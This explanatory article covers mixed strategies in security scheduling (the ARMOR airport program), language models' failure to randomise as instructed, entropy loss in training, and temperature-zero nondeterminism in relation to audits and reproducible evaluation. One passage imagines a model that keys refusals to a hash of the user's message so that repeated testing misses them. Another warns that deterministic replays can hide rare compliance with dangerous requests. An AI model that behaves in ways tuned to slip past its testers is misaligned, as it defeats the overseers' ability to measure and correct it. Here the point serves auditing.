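If both choose at the same time, the leader picks A, which gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead announces a fair coin flip between A and B, the follower averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so the follower picks D and the leader averages 3.5. An announcement can't help the leader this way in a zero-sum game, but Pita and colleagues don't treat airport security as zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may benefit from the publicity.

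ARMOR combines estimates of the damage an attack would cause, the chance of catching the attacker on each road, and how likely each type of attacker is. It then calculates the best probabilities and draws a schedule from them. For example, suppose the police can staff two of three checkpoints, and the third protects little of value. ARMOR would probably staff the two important checkpoints 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time.

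Officers can override the schedule, for instance when they have intelligence about a particular road. If they forbid the third checkpoint in the illustration, the two important ones are certain to be staffed, which makes the schedule predictable. The program warns officers when they force a combination that should be rare or forbid one that should be common, but they can still go ahead.

### What evaluations of ARMOR found

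Much of the evidence comes from the model itself. By its estimates, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. This supports weighting the probabilities, but the estimates assume that the payoffs supplied by police experts are correct and that attackers respond rationally. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) tested some of these assumptions in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. Two of the four authors had helped to build ARMOR. The schedules hardly changed when the researchers quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, but they warn that other errors in the payoffs could change the schedule a great deal.

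In laboratory experiments, volunteers planned attacks in a game about pirates and treasure. ARMOR's method did better than uniform randomisation whether the volunteers knew the defenders' probabilities exactly, partly or not at all. The volunteers played for small payments, though, and real attackers may behave differently.

Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, but nobody knows how many weapons got past them or how many the old schedule would have caught. Before ARMOR, the police staffed one checkpoint for a whole day. Afterwards, a larger budget let them run several, and they moved them during the day. Because of these other changes, even a clear rise in arrests would not have shown that randomisation caused it.

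Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off to compare days, but called this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They also had no good way to count attackers who had stayed away. Security experts praised the system, and officers left its schedules unchanged. That suggests the police found it useful, but doesn't measure how much safer the airport became.

### Inspecting a schedule that nobody can foresee

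An auditor who has the probabilities for the two terminals can calculate that no attacker will gain more than 5/6 on average, without knowing where the guard will be tomorrow. The auditor would learn less from attendance records alone. Over 30 days, a guard who follows the best schedule will spend about 25 days at the first terminal, but any number from 21 to 29 would be unremarkable. A guard who went there with probability 3/4 would usually fall in the same range. In Los Angeles, one checkpoint went unused for a week and then received 14% of the placements the next week, so a short record can look very different from the policy behind it.

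The auditor would also need to know how the schedule is drawn. A guard who spends five days at the first terminal and every sixth day at the second visits each with the right frequency but, like a rat that strictly alternates, is easy to predict. A guard whose schedule comes from a random number generator is also easy to predict if an attacker has the seed. If the seed stays secret until the schedule has run, an auditor can then use it to confirm that nobody tampered with the draws.

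Randomness helps inspectors for the same reason it helps fleeing prey, because their opponents can learn from earlier encounters. The drawback is that inspectors sometimes leave the more valuable terminal unguarded, just as prey sometimes flee at a slightly worse angle.

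## Language models asked to make random choices

ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport program, calculated its probabilities and then used a random number generator to make the draw. A language model that has to choose at random usually does both steps by writing text. Models can often work out the right probabilities, but without outside help their choices rarely follow them.

### Random tokens and random choices

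Suppose a user asks a model to answer "heads" with probability 70% and "tails" otherwise, and sends the same request a thousand times. The decoder draws each answer using the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives "heads" a probability of 99%, about 990 of the answers will be heads, rather than the 700 or so the user wanted.

A model told to answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time, when it answers immediately, follows the instruction only if it assigns those probabilities to the two answers and the temperature is 1. At temperature 0.5, the same model would answer "heads" 84% of the time, and at temperature 2, only 60%.

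Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, and the answer is usually settled by the end of that reasoning. A 70/30 split between heads and tails then has to come from the reasoning itself. A model that writes "heads is more likely, so I will say heads" gives the same answer every time, however much its wording varies. A model that writes down a number from 0 to 99 and answers heads if the number is below 70 meets the instruction, as long as it is equally likely to write each number.

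*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) adds that tokens and actions rarely correspond. For example, "move left" and "move right" start with the same token, so the model has to put the right probabilities on a later one. The sampler's randomness is enough when any variety will do, as when a program prompts a model for many variations on an algorithm and keeps the best, but not when the probabilities matter.

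### How closely models match a requested probability

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. One distribution was the 70/30 choice, with 1 and 0 in place of heads and tails. Seven models missed the target by about 30 percentage points, as a model would if it always gave the likelier answer. One model passed a statistical test on this choice, and no model passed on any of the other 14 distributions. Models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single answer, because they could adjust later numbers to compensate for earlier ones. The best model then passed on six distributions.

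Larger models are not reliably better at making random choices. For *UnpredictaBench* (2026), Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues wrote 448 problems that each ask for one random outcome, such as a shuffled list or the number of faulty parts in an inspection. They gave each problem to each model 100 separate times, with reasoning switched off, and used a lenient test to compare the answers with real random draws. No model passed the test on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a much smaller model, passed on 18%.

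Reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six recent models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. With reasoning switched on, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always picked the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but following the instruction would have produced about 166. Qwen3.8's average error was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first.

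When Foster asked Gemini for a 50/50 choice, it picked the letter named in the instruction 35% of the time when that letter came first in the list of options and 67% of the time when it came second. These two biases happened to cancel out, so Gemini seemed to do well overall, picking the named letter 51% of the time.

Foster also let the models see their own earlier choices. In all 48 sequences of ten 50/50 choices, Gemma 4 picked each letter exactly five times. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of the 48. Five of the six models switched letters from one choice to the next at least 80% of the time, so an opponent could usually predict the next choice from the last one.

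### Playing against an opponent

The same six models played matching pennies with unequal prizes. The table shows one version of the game, with Row's prize listed first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row picks Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Row's equilibrium policy is to pick Top half the time. The $80 prize does not change that, because Row's probabilities have to make Left and Right equally good for Column, and Column's prizes do not depend on Row's. The large prize instead changes Column's equilibrium policy to picking Left only one time in eight.

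With reasoning on, every model playing Row picked Top in at least 95% of replies. So did 96% of the people in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt. A Column player who expects this can always pick Right and earn $20 instead of an average of $15, which leaves Row with $10 instead of an average of $18.75. In a single game, picking Top is still sensible if the chance of Column picking Left is more than one in eight. The habit becomes dangerous when the game is repeated, because an opponent who learns it from one copy of a model could use it against other copies.

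Foster read a sample of the models' replies, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, which was playing Column. In all 48, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for one action, so the models did not fail because they lacked the theory. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Such habits do more harm in a security example by Gu and colleagues, who told Gemini models to act as a patrol agent that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit its choices. An attacker who knows the probabilities will attack the server that the agent inspects least. If the agent follows the instruction, this attack succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate any policy can achieve. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected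 server C 70% of the time and server D about 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The lowest attack success rate among the three models was 96.6%.

The description of a game can also affect models' choices. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), when the wording led models to guess what the opponent was thinking, they were less likely to consider the equilibrium and their answers became erratic.

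### Supplying the randomness from outside

The simplest remedy is to give the model a random number. When Foster let the models request one, their average error on the stated probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Perfectly random choices would show a similar error in samples of this size.

A tool helps only if the model uses it. In the matching-pennies game, Haiku requested a number for nearly every decision and came close to the equilibrium. Gemma 4 requested one for only 7% of its decisions in the versions with larger prizes for Row, and it played no better than without the tool. An opponent could still have earned about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium amount against four of the six models.

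The tool a model uses to make random choices must also be random. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, and the models called Python's random number function. But the environment that ran the code apparently started from the same seed each time, so separate requests returned the same number. The researchers then told the models to seed the generator with the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so reliably, but Gemini 2.5 did not. Models that had to invent a seed favoured certain seeds, which brought back the original bias.

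Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted a standard statistical method called rejection sampling. Ordinary software flips a fair coin, and the model decides whether to accept the result. If the model rejects it, the software flips again. The method, called verbalized rejection sampling, accepts an outcome x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

Here P is an outcome's target probability, Q is its probability with the software's coin, and M is the largest value of P/Q. For 70% heads, M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every head and, on average, three of every seven tails. Half of all flips are then accepted heads and about 21% are accepted tails, so 70% of the accepted flips are heads.

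The model still has to make a random decision about tails, but errors in that decision matter less. If it accepts tails 53% of the time instead of 43%, the share of heads falls only from 70% to about 65%. Xiao and colleagues tested four models at 101 target probabilities, and in most cases the method cut the error by more than half. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The error also fell somewhat when the researchers kept the wording of the request but removed the coin flip, so part of the gain came from the wording. Asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

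### Making randomness out of text

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a prompting method meant to work without an outside source of randomness. The model writes a random string of characters and then calculates its choice from the string. Models often add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after division. For the 70/30 choice, a model could divide the sum by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is between 0 and 6.

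This can work even if the string is not very random, because adding many character codes together cancels out most of the bias in each one. Suppose each character has a 60% chance of an odd code, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is then odd 48% of the time, the sum of three 50.4%, and the sum of ten almost exactly half the time.

The researchers tested five models on a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, repeating each set of 100 requests ten times. The table shows how far the models' answers were from the target. A perfect match scores 0, and always answering tails scores 117.

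| Model | Plain instruction | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 |
| Pseudorandom generator | – | 1.9 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a model using the method roughly broke even against ten programs that search for patterns in their opponent's moves. The same model did worse when Misaki and Akiba simply told it to play randomly.

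The method works less well with small models, which make mistakes in the arithmetic. A model may also take a shortcut and use only the string's first character, which tends to be the same each time. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that uses two seeds, but warns against using it for cryptographic keys or where money is directly at stake.

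Verbalized sampling aims for variety rather than an exact probability. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, each with a probability, instead of a single joke or story. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary requests. The stated probabilities may add little, however. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did about as well as asking for a list of all possible answers, or slightly worse.

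### How training narrows a model's choices

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to be helpful or to reason well. Much of the narrowing seems to happen in the later training. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and read off the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo-3-7B gave each digit between 6% and 14%, for an entropy of about 3.27 bits out of a possible 3.32. The version trained to reason gave one digit 69%, and its entropy was about 1.46 bits.

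Ratings by people are one likely cause. Many developers train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The usual training method limits how far the model can move from its starting point. According to their analysis, when several answers are equally good, this method raises each answer's original probability to the power

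γ = 1 + α/β

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the limit. If γ is 2, a 70/30 split between two equally good jokes becomes 84/16, the same change that halving the temperature would make.

Reinforcement learning narrows the distribution for another reason. A reasoning model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect on entropy depends on how likely those tokens already were. Raising the probability of one of two options from 70% to 80% lowers entropy from 0.88 to 0.72 bits, while raising it from 10% to 20% increases entropy from 0.47 to 0.72 bits. Successful attempts mostly contain tokens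 that the model already favoured, so entropy usually falls.

Ordinary rewards favour whichever action is best, even by a small margin. Rewarding individual answers can't teach a model a 70/30 split between "heads" and "tails", because no single answer is right or wrong.

### Paying a model to keep its options open

Developers can counter the narrowing during training with an entropy bonus. The training then maximises

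expected reward + w × entropy

where w sets how much the entropy counts. For a single choice among actions with known values Q, the best policy has a simple form. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This requires Q(a) − w × ln p(a) to be equal for all actions, with entropy measured in natural logarithms, so

p(a) = e^(Q(a)/w) / (sum of e^(Q/w) over all actions)

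If heads is worth 1 and tails 0, a weight of 1.18 gives 70% heads and a weight of 0.5 gives 88%. As the weight approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic, though actions of equal value always get equal probabilities. The formula looks like the one for temperature, with values in place of scores and w in place of T, but the bonus changes the probabilities that the model learns rather than how the decoder draws from a finished model.

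### What narrowing does to performance

Researchers often measure the effect of narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, its average pass@1 is 10%, but in 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training then makes it always solve the first and never the second, its average pass@1 rises to 50% and its average pass@256 falls to 50%.

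*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern. During reinforcement learning, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports an exception. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

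Some of the narrowing also seems unnecessary. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write the text and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This combination kept 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, gave more varied answers than the trained model, and had a higher pass@256.

Keeping entropy up during training can improve the final model. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with more entropy over training as a whole tended to reach higher test accuracy, and that a drop in the last few steps did little harm. Models trained with their entropy-preserving methods also learned new tasks more easily afterwards.

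Higher entropy isn't always better, though. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls:

R = −a × e^H + b

On this formula, a model improves by using up its entropy, and its performance can't rise above b − a once H reaches zero. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance varied so much between tasks that entropy was a poor predictor of performance on most benchmarks. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that too much entropy can also stall training by obscuring the reward signal.

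### What a low temperature leaves in place

An overseer who sets the temperature to zero removes the sampler's randomness, but the model's choices can still depend on details of its context that should not matter. In one version of Foster's game, the two actions were equally good. In all 480 replies, Gemma 4, playing Row with a base prize of $100 and answering immediately, picked whichever action was listed first. These replies were sampled at temperature 1, and a lower temperature would only strengthen the preference for the first action. A tester who repeated the question with Top listed first would conclude that the model always picks Top, while one who shuffled the order and pooled the answers would find Top 50% of the time and might conclude that the model chooses at random with equal odds.

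Labels can have a similar effect. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often if the action was labeled J rather than F.

In principle, a model could also calculate a choice from its context, as it does with a random string. For example, it could add up the characters in a user's message and refuse the request if the sum is divisible by 100. At temperature zero, it would refuse about one request in a hundred across many users, but a tester who sent the same message a thousand times would see either no refusals or a thousand. To detect this, an overseer has to vary the wording, labels and order of the options, and count the answers to each version separately.

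## Why the same model gives different answers at temperature zero

A language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, even when the temperature is set to zero and the wording, labels and order stay the same. Variation that remains when the input and all settings, including the seed, are identical is called nondeterminism. In language models, most of it comes from rounding, and it can prevent an auditor from reproducing a result even if the model hasn't changed.

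### Addition that depends on the order

On paper, people can add numbers in any order and get the same total. On a computer, the order can matter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with 1e20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits here. That is too few to record the 0.1 next to such a large number, so in the first line the 0.1 disappears before the subtraction.

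Less extreme numbers can cause the same problem. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds that to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

A language model performs an enormous number of such sums to compute each token's score. Many models use a 16-bit number format, BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, compared with about seven for the 32-bit format FP32.

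### How a busy server changes a sentence

Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model generates text, the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish rarely affects how their results are added up. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time. This contradicts a popular explanation for nondeterminism, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and their results are therefore added up differently each time.

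Batch size can change from one run to the next, because a server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. In a large batch, one core can add up all the numbers in a sum. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine their partial results. Splitting a sum groups the same numbers differently, which can change the rounding.

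Someone who knew every request in the batch could, in principle, predict the result. A user can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

Answers can vary even when a request isn't batched with others. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one request by itself several times on an H100, a common GPU, and got more than one text. At the 280th step, one token's score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. The differences disappeared when the researchers switched off one component of the standard software.

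In BF16, scores of this size can change only in steps of 0.125. A change of one step multiplies or divides a token's weight by e^0.125, or about 1.13. At temperature zero this usually makes no difference, because the top token is well ahead of the next, but it can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and about 46.6% each in another, with "have" just ahead. The first two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.13, so a single rounding step could account for the change.

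Once one token differs between two runs, the model is continuing a different text in each. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a server handling six requests per second. Typically the first few hundred tokens were the same in both runs, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most of the texts quickly diverged.

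Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and received 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the kernels with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

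Nondeterminism also affects sampling at higher temperatures, even with a fixed seed. If rounding moves the boundary between two tokens from 0.67 to 0.68, the same draw of 0.675 picks the first token instead of the second. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more from run to run than those close to 0 or 1. A model that is confident about most tokens and writes short answers should therefore be less affected.

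### How much the answers and scores change

Many of these differences only affect the wording. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always at temperature zero. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed with the load on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would not notice that some answers had changed.

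A changed token can change what an agent does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call a function, and in two of them the call changed with the batch. If one call in a hundred could change this way, about 40% of runs with 50 calls would contain at least one such call. This is one reason coding agents' scores vary at temperature zero.

Reasoning models write long texts, which gives rounding more chances to change the output. Yuan and colleagues tested two small reasoning models and two small ordinary ones at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

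| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the abstract is a standard deviation, which understates the gap between the best and worst scores. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17 points. The spread is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point, but over 90% of its answers still differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

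FP32 roughly doubles the time and memory a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but does all its arithmetic in 32. It was nearly as consistent as FP32 and used 34% less memory. If testers have the resources, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running each problem several times, and reporting the average score with error bars. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in size in the largest models.

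### Servers that always add in the same order

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab made kernels batch-invariant by having each one always divide its sums the same way, even when another way would be faster. In a speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

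Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang's developers reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

But besides varying its batches, a server may process a long prompt in several chunks, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes still produced exactly the same token scores when conditions like these changed. The table shows how many comparisons matched when both programs used the FlashAttention 3 attention kernels.

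| Program and model | Different batch | Different chunks | Reading a text instead of writing it | Reusing stored calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, Gemma3-4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

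SGLang also failed for Llama with another set of attention kernels: scores from reading and writing matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. Their test compared scores down to the last bit, and most tiny differences would not change a token. Still, an auditor can't assume that a deterministic mode works equally well for every model.

Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave computer-checked proofs that its scheduling and storage do not affect a request's scores and that its kernels give the same result in every batch. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' ordinary modes.

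Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, greatly reduces the slowdown. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that differences arise because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control this choice and fixes them in advance. With two larger models on four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary servers, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme figures come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower servers could handle them. When the researchers lowered the load in two cases to prevent this, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

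Detent has to be tuned to the kind of requests it will receive. In one test, settings tuned for short chats made it about four times slower on long documents. Changing the settings can also change the generated text, so an auditor has to use the same settings as the original run.

### Should every user pay for repeatability?

Gond and colleagues argue that making every request deterministic takes too much computing time and engineering work for ordinary use. In one of their tests, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. They add that developers would have to write and maintain a second set of kernels. They also argue that only some tasks, such as audits and software tests, need exact repetition, and that creative users may prefer variety.

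The paper's own solution, LLM-42, generates text in the ordinary way. For requests that need checking, it then recomputes groups of tokens in a fixed order. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. In the paper's tests, the server never had to do this for more than half of the requests.

Other systems also protect only selected requests. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size so that kernels don't change their method, but it processes prompts one at a time. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a version of this approach took over three times as long as ordinary batching. Their system, BlockLock, reserves a fixed amount of space for every prompt in a batch, so the protected request's sums keep the same shape whatever other users send. One version took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard software library. Its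 guarantee holds only if the batch size stays the same.

Detent's results weaken the argument about speed. In a chat test with a small model, making every request deterministic added 3.5 to 5.1% to the typical response time. LLM-42 was slower even when only 2% of its requests were deterministic, though it had slightly higher throughput on long documents when no more than a fifth of requests were deterministic.

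Repeatable arithmetic doesn't have to reduce variety. A server can use a new seed for each creative request and save it in case someone needs to reproduce the output. On each of three models, Xin and colleagues replayed 512 texts sampled at temperature 1, in different batches, and every one matched bit for bit.

Developers may also want deterministic servers to keep training stable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's attempts and another uses them to update the model, and rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe known to collapse. The reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 over about 200 steps with ordinary software, but training stayed stable with Detent, which made the two programs agree exactly.

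All these systems run on models that the researchers could install themselves. Companies that offer models as a service promise less consistency. tairc's *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* reports that Anthropic says in its documentation that identical requests can produce different outputs at temperature zero, and that Google Cloud describes a fixed seed as best-effort.

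### What a replay can prove

With deterministic serving, an auditor can rerun a request and check whether the model produces the recorded output with those settings. If even one token differs, the model, the software, the settings or the record must have changed. On an ordinary server, a developer could plausibly blame the difference on rounding. Exact replay also helps engineers debug failures, because they can change one thing and know that it caused any new behaviour.

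But a replay shows only one of the model's possible runs, so it can miss variation that users encounter. An auditor who tested Qwen3-235B on the deterministic server would have seen the same birthplace for Feynman 1,000 times, while eight in 1,000 users of the ordinary server saw another. That difference is harmless, but the model could also be nearly tied between refusing a dangerous request and beginning to answer it. It might then refuse every time on the deterministic server but sometimes comply on the ordinary one. To estimate how often it complies, an auditor needs many fresh runs on the kind of server the public uses.

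A replay also requires detailed records. Combining the advice of Yuan and colleagues and Xin and colleagues with two guidance documents, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, an auditor would want to record:

- the exact version of the model, its number format and the company that ran it
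- the serving software and its version, including any deterministic mode and kernel settings
- the type and number of GPUs and the batch size
- the full prompt, including hidden instructions and templates, and the temperature, other sampling settings and seed
- every response from a tool or website, and copies of any data the agent used
- the version of the test's own code, the scoring rules, and the full output of any model that graded the answers
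- the purpose of each run, so that trial runs don't get mixed up with final ones

Hsu and colleagues suggest that if some of this is confidential, the developer publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would no longer match the files if anyone changed them.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes an attempt to remove this difference. Until such methods are common, an auditor needs the same type of GPU to reproduce a run. Outside auditors usually can't see which GPUs or kernels a commercial service uses, so they would need the company's help.

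### What guidance and audit laws ask for

NAAIMES is an international network of government AI institutes whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero. It advises evaluators to run each test item several times, record the number of runs, and report the uncertainty of the results. It doesn't set a minimum number of runs or call for exact replay.

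The guidance covers tests of what a model can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though NAAIMES says many of the recommended practices also apply to agents. Repetition is especially important in the excluded tests because the harmful behaviour may be rare.

NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model evaluations are reproducible. "Reproducible" could mean that a run can be replayed exactly or that fresh runs get about the same score.

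In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US agency NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft voluntary guidance. The agency wrote that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In a working draft without legal force, Hsu and colleagues recommend repeated runs for agents in banks and other financial firms, with more runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. They note that US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

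Illinois has gone further than other states on audits. SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and explain any failure to comply. Skadden's description does not mention repeating safety tests, a minimum number of runs, or exact replay. Any such requirement would have to come from the auditing standards, which so far barely cover language models, or from the safety framework that each developer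 has to write for itself. If a developer commits to 100 runs of each test in its framework, an auditor can check whether it carried them out, but a developer that commits to only one might pass the audit with a result that nobody can reproduce.

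## Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Most researchers who test a coding agent run it once on each task and report the share of tasks it solves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus repeated such tests ten times to see how much an unchanged agent's score varies.

They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Contamination makes a high score less impressive, but researchers can still measure how much the score varies.

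Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding, and the larger Devstral-2. The scaffolds were nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal program, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. The researchers ran all six combinations at the temperature the model's developers suggest and at zero, for a total of 60,000 runs with about 31 tool calls each.

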